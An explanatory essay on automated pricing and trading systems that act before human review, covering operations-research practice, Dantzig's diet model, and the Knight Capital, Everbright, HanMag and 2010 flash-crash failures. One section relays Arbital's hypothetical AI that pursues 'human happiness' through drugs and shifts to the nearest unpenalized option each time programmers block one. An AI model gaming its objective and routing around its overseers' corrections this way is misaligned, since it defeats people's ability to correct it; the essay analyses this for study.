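# Automated pricing and trading systems that act before human review

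## Human review in operations research and the question the cases raise

Automated pricing and trading systems are computer programs that set prices, place bids, or buy and sell without a person checking each action first. Online shops use them to adjust prices in response to competitors, advertisers to bid for space on web pages, and brokers to trade shares faster than anyone could type an order. They usually go unnoticed, and the public knows them mainly through a few failures: the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within the hour; a biology book that two sellers' programs drove to $23.7 million on Amazon; Knight Capital, a US broker that lost hundreds of millions of dollars in one morning in 2012; and Zillow, a property website that bought thousands of houses at prices based on its models and then stopped buying houses.

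Some writers on AI risk treat failures like these as early examples of a program pursuing a stated goal in ways its designers never wanted. People have run goal-seeking programs since the 1940s in operations research, which uses mathematical models and optimization to plan production, transport, inventory, prices and the like. These programs constantly produce absurd answers, which mostly do no damage because somebody looks at them first. Short accounts of the famous failures usually leave out the details needed to tell whether those failures resemble these mostly harmless errors or something worse.

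### Build, solve, look, correct

Rajgopal, in *Principles and Applications of Operations Research*, describes the textbook method of abstracting the essential elements of a problem into a model, then analysing the model to get an optimal solution. The model consists of quantities to decide on, an objective (a formula that scores every possible plan) and constraints, which rule plans out. An optimizer is a program that searches the possible actions for the one that scores best on the stated objective.

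*It Was a Magical Box* (Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell, 2025) includes a small example. A factory earns $200 on each color printer and $70 on each black-and-white one. One team can build at most 20 color printers a day, another at most 30 black-and-white ones, and both depend on a machine that handles at most 35 printers a day. If c and b are the numbers of color and black-and-white printers built each day, the problem is to maximize 200c + 70b subject to c ≤ 20, b ≤ 30 and c + b ≤ 35. The best plan is to build 20 color printers and 15 black-and-white ones, which earns $5,050 a day.

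Suppose the analyst forgets the color team's limit. The best plan then becomes 35 color printers and nothing else, for $7,000 a day, but the factory cannot carry it out. Someone who knows the factory has to spot the problem, because the plan has the higher score and nothing in the arithmetic shows that it is unworkable.

Spotting a missing constraint is a routine part of operations research. IBM's *Define all constraints*, a documentation page for its optimization software, describes a typical case. A client wants a reliable telecommunication network, with at least two paths between every pair of nodes. The software produces one huge loop through every node. Traffic can go around the loop in either direction, so every pair of nodes has two paths, but some are very long. The client sees the design and rejects it, and the designer goes back to the model.

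The 15 model builders whom Lawless and colleagues interviewed, in fields from farming to defense, described much the same loop. One veteran analyst in transportation said that "99% of the time" the customer has left something out. Another interviewee thought that showing people a proposed solution was about the best way to make them examine it critically. This makes sense, because a planner who could never list every rule of the business will still recognize when one is broken. The checks are mostly informal. Developers look over the output for plausibility (the interviewers call these "sniff tests"), or start with no constraints and add them one at a time to see whether the answer changes as expected. A few write separate programs to validate the solution or the data. Six of the 15 were doctoral students, though, and the 99% is a figure of speech rather than a count. The interviews show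 that review is normal practice, but they don't measure how often it misses problems.

Experienced practitioners also try to catch nonsense before the solver runs. Brown and Rosenthal (2008), in *Optimization Tradecraft*, drew on hundreds of projects and advised analysts to put a bound on every decision by hand. For example, an analyst might work out how many cars the factory could build with all the steel the world made this year. If the answer is 2.1, or 10 trillion, the data or the model is wrong. A solver computes bounds automatically, but it cannot detect that the data behind them are bogus. Brown and Rosenthal also warned that optimization has a reputation for "amplifying small changes in inputs into breathtaking changes in advice", so they feed the previous plan back into the model and limit how far the new one may depart from it.

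DeJans (2026), in *The Fifth Column*, describes a recent industrial case of the full cycle, drawn from two years of work on production planning at a large manufacturer that he does not name. The first model maximized profit by swinging production between product lines from month to month. Its plans were mathematically correct but unworkable for the plants and suppliers. The planners, who had always smoothed such swings by hand, objected: "You cannot jerk a plant around like that." DeJans restructured the model to find the maximum profit first, then choose the plan with the smallest monthly swings among those that came close to it.

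DeJans also gives examples of human reviewers getting things wrong. He watched one planner spend 45 minutes honoring a supplier minimum that had expired two quarters earlier. A procurement manager had been protecting a purchase commitment without noticing that it cost hundreds of thousands of dollars per planning cycle, and dropped it the same afternoon that the model calculated the cost. DeJans now works for Gurobi, which sells optimization software, so he has some reason to favor stories in which software does better than people. Even so, his account is a useful reminder that the person isn't always right.

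### Dantzig's diet

The best-known story about this cycle concerns George Dantzig's own diet. Dantzig devised the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear problems like the printer example, and in *The Diet Problem* (1990) he recalls how he came to test it on food. The economist George Stigler had already looked for the cheapest diet that would keep a person healthy. Working from 77 foods and nine nutritional requirements, but without an exact method, he found a diet that cost $39.93 a year at 1939 prices. In the fall of 1947, nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 man-days applying the simplex method to the same data and found the true minimum, $39.69. Stigler never meant anyone to eat this way. "No one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone," he wrote (quoted in Conversable Economist, *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem*, 2025).

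A few years later, Dantzig had moved to the RAND Corporation in California. His doctor had told him to lose weight, and he decided to let a computer choose his meals. The new model covered more than 500 foods and allowed fewer than 1,500 calories a day. Because diets leave people hungry, he chose to maximize the feeling of fullness instead of minimizing cost. He approximated fullness by scoring each food by its weight minus the weight of the water in it. He told his wife, Anne, to cook whatever the computer chose, starting that evening.

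The first menu was odd but edible, except that it included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig's data source listed vinegar as a weak acid with no water in it, so the model counted every gallon as solid food. The calorie figure must also have been wrong, because 500 gallons would fit under the calorie ceiling only if vinegar had less than one calorie per liter. Dantzig decided that vinegar was not a food and ran the model again.

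The next day's menu included 200 bouillon cubes. This time the data may have been correct. Fitting 200 cubes into under 1,500 calories means less than 7.5 calories a cube, which is believable for a small block of salt and dried stock, and nearly all of a cube's weight is dry. The model had no limit on salt. Dantzig stirred four cubes into a cup of hot water, tried it and spat it out. He called his doctor to ask why the official requirements set no maximum for salt, and the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig then capped bouillon at three cubes a day, which he says was the origin of upper bounds on variables in linear programming.

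The next menu included two pounds of bran a day. Anne doubted Dantzig would make it to the hospital, so he set an upper limit on bran. The following menu was almost identical, except that two pounds of blackstrap molasses replaced the bran. Anne had had enough. She said she had been studying the menus and could use some of the good ideas in them, and she put him on her own diet, on which he lost 22 pounds.

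Dantzig published this account nearly forty years after the event and told it for laughs, so the order of events is probably more reliable than the figures. The episode stayed funny because each menu was only a proposal. Dantzig read the quantities out over the telephone, Anne laughed, and nobody bought any vinegar. When he did try something, he tried four bouillon cubes rather than 200. The menus were eventually useful because Anne could draw on them in making her own decisions. Geoffrion (1976) generalized this in *The Purpose of Mathematical Programming is Insight, Not Numbers*, arguing that, at least in strategic work, the true purpose of an optimization model is to develop insights that help people plan, whatever its official purpose.

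### Edge instantiation and nearest unblocked strategy

Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend, later named both problems with the menus. The names come from Arbital, a reference site for which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote many of the entries.

Edge instantiation means that an optimizer meets its stated goal through an extreme case that its designers did not intend. The standard example in Arbital's *Edge instantiation* is an artificial agent told to fill a cauldron, which floods the workshop if its score keeps rising with the amount of water. Maximizing some aspects of a solution tends to push the unconstrained ones, such as salt in Dantzig's diet, to extreme values. The entry credits this general observation to the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

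If a linear model has a best plan, at least one best plan lies at a corner of the region that the constraints mark out. This is a theorem, and it covers both the printer problem and the diet. But the plan for 20 color printers and 15 black-and-white ones is also at a corner, and it is perfectly good. Cook (2015), in *Natural optima occur in the middle*, suggests treating an optimum at an extreme point as a sign that something unrealistic in the model may have pushed it there. One of his readers replied that some things really are linear. An answer at the edge is therefore a reason to look harder, but it is edge instantiation only if what the objective scores also differs from what people wanted.

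When designers forbid one unwanted solution, an optimizer tends to pick the most similar one still allowed, called the nearest unblocked strategy. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives the hypothetical example of an AI whose goal is human happiness. The AI plans to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and add a penalty for heroin, so the AI switches to cocaine. When they penalize every drug on the official schedule, it turns to a new drug that no schedule lists. Later it considers paying humans to do the injecting.

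The entry sets three conditions: the program must conduct some kind of search, the domain must be rich enough that nobody can be sure of having described all the neighbors of the forbidden option, and the designers must lack an exact definition of what they value. Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition because anyone can list the nine squares and check that no other square is equivalent to the center.

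Bran and molasses fit the pattern almost perfectly. The step from vinegar to bouillon fits more loosely, since vinegar came from a false entry and bouillon from a missing limit, though both did well because they supposedly provided a lot of dry weight for very few calories. Dantzig also had an advantage that the hypothetical programmers lack, because his list held some 500 foods and a patient person could have set a limit on every one.

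A commenter named Paul objected, underneath the Arbital entry, that nobody sensible would build a system to maximize something and then rule out the bad solutions with ad hoc penalties, because such a design "looks totally doomed." Ordinary operations research works in much the same way. Analysts maximize a crude objective, see a stupid answer and add a constraint, and they have done this profitably for decades. It probably works because a person sees each stupid answer before it is put into practice. According to the Arbital entry, however, edge instantiation should be much less severe in weak systems than in advanced ones, so people who patch it successfully in weak systems may wrongly conclude that they know how to handle it.

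### Errors that look reasonable

Human review easily catches an answer like 500 gallons of vinegar because the amount is ridiculous. Conversable Economist points out that an incompletely stated problem can also yield answers that are deeply flawed in non-obvious ways, and a quick plausibility check does little to catch those.

One such flaw arises even when the objective is exactly right. When an optimizer picks the option with the highest of many noisy estimates, that option is, on average, worse than its estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its name.

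A reviewer who looks at one chosen option at a time will see a plausible number every time. The bias shows up only when someone compares a whole batch of estimates with the actual outcomes, and this applies to programs that buy houses. Human review is therefore a safeguard only if the reviewer is able to see the error.

### Optimizers and fixed rules

Many automated systems do not search for anything. A fixed rule is a program that computes its action from a set formula, such as "0.9983 times the rival's price". It has no objective and compares no alternatives. If the rival's price is absurd, the output will be absurd too, but the program has not found a loophole, because it does not search for one.

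A fixed pricing rule and a system that searches for the best price can be hard to tell apart from outside, because both post prices without human review and both can post an absurd one. The distinction matters because edge instantiation and nearest unblocked strategy are claims about search. If someone blocks one output of a fixed rule, the formula and the block together determine the new output, with no tendency toward the next-best way of scoring well.

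Some programs fall between fixed formulas and systems that search for better ones. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described one example, a checkers machine, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). The machine at first weighs each move by a rigid formula, then periodically works out which weights would have best fitted the won games and plays on with those. It resembles a somewhat elaborate fixed formula within a single game, but over many games it is clearly searching for a better one. Wiener reported that machines of this kind could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play. Pricing programs that learn from their own sales belong in the same category.

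### When the program acts first

Wiener's larger point was that people can in principle criticize what a machine does, but if the machine is fast enough, the criticism arrives long after it could have helped. If a machine's action is too "fast and irrevocable" to interrupt, he wrote, people had better make sure beforehand that the goal they give it is the one they actually want and not "a colorful imitation of it".

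In Wiener's own example, a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum productivity, and the owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A control loop can fail over half a year as well as in half a second if feedback arrives more slowly than the system acts. Wiener also distinguished having an off switch from knowing when to press it. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles may work perfectly but who falls over because he receives no signal of where his limbs are.

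Together with Dantzig's kitchen, this suggests that optimizers regularly produce answers that would do harm if carried out, and that in operations research a person sees those answers first and stops them. If review made optimizers manageable, then systems that act before review show what happens without it. Markets ought to be the place to look, because companies there have let programs act on their own with real money for years.

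The inference has some weaknesses. Firms choose to drop human review where speed is profitable or where they expect individual mistakes to cost little, and they usually replace it with another safeguard, such as an automatic cap on order size. The comparison is therefore rarely between human review and no safeguard at all. The famous cases are known because they were spectacular, so they are a poor guide to how often such failures happen. Most basically, a case bears on the inference only if an optimizer was involved and its search contributed to the damage.

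### Five questions for each case

A case supports the worry about AI if a program searched for ways to meet its goal, the search exploited a gap in that goal, and there is some sign that neither more capability nor another round of patching would have helped. If a correction closed the gap for good, the case looks like operations research with the review step in the wrong place. Other cases may be accidents with software that happened to be connected to a market.

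1. Was the program searching for a high score or following a fixed rule? A firm's description of its "algorithm" seldom settles this, and the useful evidence is an account of how the program computed its next action. Dantzig's program searched.

2. Did the harm come from that search exploiting a gap between score and intention, or from a fault in software, deployment or settings? The two can overlap. The false entry for vinegar was an ordinary data error, and under a fixed rule that served oatmeal every morning it would have sat in the table forever without consequence. It mattered because the search went through 500 foods and landed on the one with the flattering mistake. A useful check is to imagine the fault repaired and the objective unchanged. With vinegar gone the diet was still absurd, so the objective and constraints were at fault too.

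3. Would a stronger optimizer with the same goal have done more harm? Arguments about AI risk lean heavily on this one, because they concern systems far more capable than any in the historical record, and nobody can rerun the events to find out. "Stronger" also has two meanings. It can mean a more thorough search of the same options, and there the diet problem is reassuring: an exact method improved on Stigler's hand-worked answer by 24 cents a year. Or it can mean reaching options that were previously out of range, which is the change that worries Yudkowsky. For a fixed rule the question barely applies, since there is no search to strengthen.

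4. After the fix, did the program reach the same result by another route? Molasses is the model of a yes. A no is informative only if the program went on running with the same goal and had room to find another route. When a company shuts the whole system down after the first disaster, there is no second round to observe.

5. What stopped it, how fast, and how much could be undone? This covers the switch and also the information that led someone to use it, which Wiener thought people were likely to forget. It covers reversibility because a slow response to a mistake that everyone can cancel may cost less than a quick response to one that nobody can. In Dantzig's case the safeguard was a phone call at about five in the afternoon, before Anne had started cooking, and the only thing past undoing was a mouthful of brine.

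## Knight Capital, 2012: what the investigation found

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because one of the eight servers that routed its share orders was still running old code. Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The fullest public account of the failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator.

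The order settled a legal case in which the investigators' task was to establish which rules Knight had broken. The firm paid a $12 million penalty and neither admitted nor denied the findings. John Allspaw, a web operations engineer, objected in Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013) that people were treating the order as a technical post-mortem. He argued that a regulator lists what staff failed to do, whereas an engineer needs to know why their actions made sense to them at the time. He is right that the order contains almost nothing about that, though it is much better on what the software did.

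### The router and the share counter

Knight's router, SMARS, received customers' orders from other parts of the firm's system and sent them to exchanges, usually in pieces. The original order is called the parent order, and the pieces are called child orders. Suppose a customer wants to buy 1,000 shares and no exchange has more than 200 on offer. The router sends several child orders, checks how many shares they bought, and sends more until it has 1,000. Without a running count, it would keep buying past 1,000, and the broker would own the surplus.

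Power Peg, an old function inside SMARS, had a counter that added up the shares bought or sold for each parent order. When the total matched the customer's order, Power Peg stopped sending child orders.

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its live servers, where an incoming order could still activate it. In 2005 the firm moved the counter to an earlier point in SMARS so that another application could use it. After the move, Power Peg could no longer register that an order was complete. Knight did not retest Power Peg, and the fault had no effect for seven years because nothing activated the code.

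The New York Stock Exchange then set August 1, 2012 as the start date for its Retail Liquidity Program, a new way of handling small investors' orders. According to Fortune (2012), the program had won approval only a month earlier, and the exchange had already changed its trading rules 35 times that year. Knight wrote new code to let its customers take part and intended it to replace Power Peg. The programmers reused Power Peg's flag, a yes/no setting attached to an order, so "yes" meant the retail program on a server with the new code but still meant Power Peg on a server with the old code.

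Knight began installing the new code on July 27, a few servers at a time, and a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight. No second technician checked the work, and the SMARS group had no written procedure requiring a check, although other groups at Knight had written procedures for installing code. *Software is infrastructure* (2025), a paper on software failures, blames both a manual process and a deployment script that failed silently, but the SEC mentions no script. The difference matters for Allspaw's first question, which is what made the technician confident that all eight servers had the code, because forgetting a server is a different mistake from trusting a script that wrongly reported success.

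*Everything but the Software* (2026), a paper about AI coding agents, cites Knight as an example of a fault that involved two features and changes made seven years apart. Someone who read only the new retail code would have found nothing wrong with it, because the fault came from the combination of a reused flag, a counter that had been moved and a server that still had the 2005 version.

### Forty-five minutes

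When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the retail orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and continuously sent child orders. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS.

In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling over 397 million shares. That averages roughly 19,000 trades per order and nearly 1,500 trades a second. The average trade was about 100 shares, so a reviewer checking trades one at a time would probably have approved nearly all of them.

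By the end, Knight was long about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks, holding shares it had never meant to buy, and short about $3.15 billion in another 74, having sold shares it would have to buy back. Its trading also moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price changed by more than 10 percent and Knight's trades made up over half the volume. On August 2 the firm put its pre-tax loss at about $440 million, in a statement printed in Finextra's *Knight Capital blames tech glitch for stock market chaos*. The SEC's later figure of $460 million is about 7 percent of the combined positions. Knight merged with a rival trading firm, GETCO, the following July.

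### What the staff saw and did

The first warning came at 8:01, when an internal system began sending automatic e-mails in response to retail orders, separate from the 212, that some customers had sent for early trading. The e-mails named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled." The system had sent 97 of them to a group of Knight employees by the time the market opened at 9:30, but nobody acted on them.

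The SEC found that Knight had not designed such e-mails as alerts, and that staff generally did not review them when they arrived. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) is therefore a little unfair to the recipients when it describes the e-mails as 97 automated alerts that went untreated. A message that a function unused for nine years is "disabled" does not sound urgent, even when it is repeated 97 times. Allspaw asks whether anyone had seen the messages before, and whether they held enough information for an engineer to act on.

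After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up on PMON, the firm's main risk-monitoring screen. PMON showed trades only after they had happened and could not block orders. It gave no automatic warnings and did not display account limits, so the person watching had to know them already. When trading was heavy, it fell behind and its figures became inaccurate.

The position was in the "33 Account", which temporarily held several kinds of trades, including those that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled customer order. The account took in positions from many sources, so staff could not quickly trace them. Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced (2012), in *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch*, reported that some Knight employees and exchange officials spotted the erratic orders within minutes and sent alarmed messages to Knight's managers. The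 program still ran for more than half an hour before anyone managed to stop it.

Knight's technology team tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. In the process, they removed the new retail code from the seven servers where it was working. Allspaw points out that engineers who see trouble just after installing something tend to go back to the last version that worked. But customers' orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", and without the new code, that setting activated Power Peg on those seven servers too, so the fault now affected all eight.

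The Knight case is stronger evidence against relying on human supervision than a case in which nobody was watching. Staff who knew the system were present and saw that something was badly wrong, but they acted on a sensible theory that turned out to be false, and made things worse. They could have stopped the problem without knowing its cause by disconnecting the router from the market, but the SEC found that Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

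*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* includes automated rollback, which restores a program's previous version when something goes wrong, among its lessons from the case. At Knight, automated rollback would have made the same change that staff made by hand, only sooner, unless it also cleared the flag. The paper's advice to check every server and delete dead code fits the facts better.

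### The $2 million limit

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the gross position in the 33 Account (its long and short holdings added together), but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The unwanted positions came to a gross $6.65 billion, more than 3,300 times the limit. They grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second over the 45 minutes. The pace was probably slower before the fault spread, but a working limit would still have stopped the router almost at once.

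Knight's other controls checked for erroneous orders at several points before they reached SMARS, but none compared the orders leaving SMARS with those that had gone in. Such a comparison would have caught Power Peg quickly, because 212 orders were going in and millions were coming out. Knight also required order prices to be within 9.5 percent of the best current quote, but this limit did not cover orders that arrived before the open for the opening auction, as all 212 did. The SEC notes in a footnote that Knight did use automatic stops elsewhere, shutting down certain strategies in one trading group when they passed their profit-and-loss limits.

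Compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls in 2011, when the SEC's market access rule began to require automatic checks of this kind. They mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

Knight had another chance to improve its controls after a smaller accident that October. It had used made-up data for a weekend disaster-recovery test, and on Monday morning one of its market-making desks was still generating live quotes from that data, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight then restricted the desk's quoting system to market hours, made it stop quoting once it had received an execution, and added a check of the test data to a recovery checklist. The SEC concluded that the firm had confined itself to changes "designed to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring." The changes were sensible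 for that system, but none of them applied to the router.

Allspaw thinks criticism of this sort is mostly hindsight. Knight's controls presumably seemed adequate to Knight on July 31, and nobody would have called them reckless if the accident had cost $1,000. A commenter, JC, replied that the regulator had called for checks at the market gateway years earlier, so expecting them was not hindsight. JC has the better argument about the missing limit, because Knight could have seen the use of a cap on its total position without foreseeing the Power Peg failure. Allspaw is more persuasive about the e-mails and the rollback, where the right choice is obvious only to someone who already knows the cause.

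### Everbright and HanMag

Two failures in 2013 followed a similar course. On August 16 Everbright Securities, a Chinese broker, was trading on gaps between the price of an index fund and the prices of the shares in it. A trader judged when a gap was worth exploiting, and software then placed orders for the whole basket of shares. Before trading began, a reviewer had set the trader's limit for the day at 80 million yuan, according to Everbright's report, which Zhang (张强) reproduces in the Northwest Normal University teaching case *内部控制与风险管理缺陷及其防控对策*.

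*光大乌龙指*, an article by Ouyang (欧阳), a finance academic at Peking University, explains what set off the failure. The trader wanted to resubmit part of an order and asked a programmer how the "resend" button worked. The programmer pressed it to demonstrate. The button should have bought 24 missing stocks, but a programming error made it buy 24 entire baskets, worth about a billion yuan each. The software generated 26,082 orders in two seconds. Because of a second fault, the software did not properly check the available funds for orders of this type, so all of them went to the exchange.

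The orders totaled 23.4 billion yuan, nearly 300 times the trader's limit, and 7.27 billion yuan's worth were executed. Cai (2013), in *Regulator sets final penalties for trading error by Everbright*, reported that the main Shanghai share index rose 5.96 percent within three minutes. In the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Q&A on “Incident of Everbright Securities” on August 16*, officials say they telephoned the firm's managers at 11:07, two minutes after the surge began, but those they reached were out of the office or did not know enough to explain it. At about the same time, the trader saw the totals, canceled the open orders and shut down the program that had generated them. Caixin's *The Day Everbright Had to Pull Power Plugs to Stop Erroneous Trading* (2013) describes the shutdown more bluntly in its title. The exchange let the trades stand, partly because every order had complied with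 its rules on price and size.

China's securities regulator blamed "design flaws" rather than human error, in a statement quoted by Beijing Review (2013). Ouyang mainly blamed people, because Everbright had put the resend function into use without testing it. *Error costs Everbright millions* (Chen, 2013) reported that the regulator also found that the system had been in use for fewer than 15 trading days and that the desk had never been part of the firm's internal risk controls. The 80 million yuan limit was no more effective than Knight's $2 million limit.

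Everbright's managers then made things worse for other investors. The company secretary told the press that rumors of an error were groundless. The trader had started selling index futures that morning to offset the risk of the unwanted shares. In the afternoon, before admitting the mistake, the firm kept selling futures and began selling funds too. The regulator treated the afternoon sales as insider trading, imposed a penalty of 523 million yuan and banned four managers from the markets for life. Ouyang estimated that, at closing prices and before the penalty, Everbright might have made a net gain of more than 50 million yuan. Small investors who had bought near the top were down by more than 4 percent.

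HanMag Securities, a South Korean broker, went out of business after a trading error. According to court rulings described in The Asia Business Daily's *'2013 Hanmaek Investment Securities Incident' Ends with Deposit Insurance Corporation Losing*, an employee was entering the settings for an automated options-trading program before the market opened on December 12. One setting, used to calculate interest, should have been the number of remaining days divided by 365, but the employee typed "remaining days/0".

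The software had no minimum price for selling and no maximum for buying. HanMag could have sold one option for 32.5 points or bought it for 34.55, but the software placed orders to sell it at 0.51 or buy it at 62.65. The firm lost 46.2 billion won in 143 seconds, according to NYIF's *Korea reveals derivatives safety measures*. Its equity capital was about 20 billion won.

HanMag could undo little of this. The next day, the Korea Exchange paid the firms on the other side of the trades, and an exchange official said that HanMag had applied to cancel only one of its mistaken orders, as Euro2day reported. Most of the firms that had gained returned the money, but Casia Capital, a hedge fund that had made about 36 billion won, did not. HanMag's bankruptcy trustee argued that the fund had set a trap by placing around 100 orders at prices no sensible seller would accept. In April 2023, South Korea's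 Supreme Court ruled for the fund, which had placed many of those orders before the market opened and had traded the same way before and after that day. The exchange eventually recovered 3.4 billion of the 41.1 billion won it was owed, according to Bizhankook's *46 Billion Won Loss in 143 Seconds*.

All three firms had an ordinary fault and no working limit to contain it. Knight had set a limit but had no mechanism to enforce it, Everbright's check failed, and HanMag's program had no price bounds. Faults that a limit catches in the first second seldom reach the newspapers, so little can be concluded from the fact that all three firms lacked a working one. The cases also don't show how often trading software goes wrong. They suggest that a crude limit on total exposure or price would have contained very different faults without anyone having to predict them.

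### The five questions

Power Peg followed a fixed rule that sent child orders until a count reached a total, and after 2005 the count never reached it. SMARS adjusted its child orders to the available liquidity, so it may have compared some options, but the loss came from Power Peg's failure to stop, not from any choice of where to trade. HanMag's program calculated prices from a bad setting, and Everbright's placed orders for a basket after a person had decided to trade.

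Seven of Knight's servers had the correct code that morning and properly handled the same kind of orders that the faulty server received, until staff removed the code. Those seven servers show how the system worked without the fault. The harm did not come from a gap between what a system is scored on and what its designers intend.

Knight's program wasn't searching, so a more capable search would have made no difference. Faster connections or a larger credit line would have increased the loss by giving the program more power, not by making it better at optimizing.

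The problem spread to the other seven servers because the staff themselves restored the old code. This only superficially resembles the nearest unblocked strategy. People intervened and the same result came back by another route, but SMARS did nothing to get around them. The accident of October 2011 doesn't fit the pattern either, since a different system failed in August 2012 for a different reason.

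Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. The New York Stock Exchange canceled trades in only six stocks, so Knight had to close its remaining positions through further trades.

By these answers, Knight was not an optimizer failure. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) similarly distinguishes accidents that software happens to cause from mistakes produced by the intelligence a system is meant to exhibit. It also mentions an extreme view that any program containing an "if statement" counts as narrow AI and all its bugs count as AI failures. Knight would qualify under that definition, but so would bugs in most ordinary software.

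The usual reply is that the case still shows how speed can make an error worse. The SEC wrote that without proper controls, the speed of automated trading can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a paper on how AI developers should respond to incidents, cites Knight as evidence that automated systems can fail faster than people can keep up. In *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (2022), Min and Borch drew on 189 interviews with people in the markets. They concluded that people have little room to intervene because markets are so tightly coupled, with each program reacting to the others in tiny fractions of a second. They also found that most trading algorithms still carry out instructions that people have defined, so failures of fixed rules are still possible.

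The reply is correct for Everbright, where the damage took two seconds, and probably for HanMag, where it took 143. It is only half right for Knight, where people noticed within minutes and had most of an hour to act. Because the system traded so fast, each minute of confusion cost about $10 million on average, but the confusion came from a bad screen, a muddled account and the lack of any instruction to disconnect first and investigate later. Knight's failure was closer to that of Wiener's patient with ataxia than to that of a machine too fast to catch.

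*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) tries to separate the chance of a fault from the harm that automation then lets it do, and multiplies the two to get expected loss. The distinction is useful, but the paper's figures for Knight are not. It calculates that a Knight deployment had about a 98 percent chance of failing, using the $440 million loss, an assumed maximum exposure of $500 million and an assumed automation factor of 0.9. One failed deployment cannot show that nearly all of them would fail. The case is informative about the harm that follows once a fault is live, which hardly depends on what caused the fault. Staff who could not stop a broken counter for 45 minutes would probably have done no better against an optimizer exploiting a gap in its goal.

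## The 2010 flash crash: one set of trades, several explanations

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6 percent in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The program most often blamed was selling $4.1 billion of stock index futures for a mutual fund company. Nobody has found a fault in this program, which apparently sold the way its users had told it to, whereas Knight's router did damage because its counter was broken. The flash crash is therefore a more plausible example than Knight of a program causing harm by pursuing its stated goal, though researchers still disagree about how much of the crash the program caused.

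### The E-mini market

A stock index future is a contract whose value follows a share index until a set date, when the two sides settle in cash. The E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and each contract was worth about $55,000 that day. A fund that owns shares can sell E-minis to protect itself against a fall in prices, because its gain on the futures would offset some of its loss on the shares. Investors can also trade the index through SPY, a fund whose own shares trade on stock exchanges. Arbitrageurs keep the two prices close together by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other.

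Buyers and sellers rarely arrive at the same moment, so market makers buy from people who want to sell now, sell to people who want to buy, and try not to hold much for long. High-frequency traders do something similar by computer, much faster. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues identified 16 such accounts in the E-mini market. These accounts did about a third of all the trading there in the three days before the crash. High-frequency traders supply much of the market's liquidity, meaning how much people can buy or sell at once without moving the price much. They were not required to keep supplying it when prices fell.

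### The official account

Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, released their findings on September 30, 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces the executive summary, with extracts from the New York Times.

By 2:30 p.m. (all times here are Eastern), worries about European debt had pushed the Dow Jones index of leading shares down about 2.5 percent. Waiting buy orders for the E-mini had shrunk from nearly $6 billion early in the morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts to protect shares that it already owned. The staff did not name the company, but officials confirmed that it was Waddell & Reed, of Kansas, as the Los Angeles Times (2010) reported. The firm had already said in May that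 it was just hedging, according to Barr (2010), in *Last week’s flash crash catalyzed by one firm?*

Waddell & Reed used an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into small ones and sends them to market over time. Barclays supplied the program, and Waddell & Reed chose the settings. The program targeted sales equal to 9 percent of the whole market's trading volume in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time."

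The firm had handled an earlier sale of at least this size differently. It had combined manual orders with several algorithms that took account of price, time and volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the whole order took about 20 minutes. Officials could not say why the firm had sold so quickly, though they speculated that it had started late in the trading day.

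High-frequency traders were probably among the first buyers. They built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they normally kept, and then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. The futures price fell about 3 percent in four minutes. Arbitrageurs bought the cheap futures and sold SPY or the underlying shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. In the next half-minute, the futures price fell faster. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, under 1 percent of the morning's level.

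At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The system does this when too few orders are waiting and the next trades would move the price by more than a set amount, which was six index points for the E-mini. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange then reopened the market with an auction. The price steadied and soon began to rise.

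The algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause. It sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, at well over twice its earlier average pace, while the price was rising rapidly. The program's heavy selling was therefore not enough by itself to push the price down, and its effect depended on how many buyers there were.

Individual shares reached their most extreme prices after the E-mini had started to recover. Many of the firms that normally quote share prices had set their systems to pause after a sharp move so that staff could check what was happening. The staff had to decide whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would later cancel some trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Some firms went back to trading by hand but could keep up with only some of the shares they usually quoted, and many withdrew from the market completely.

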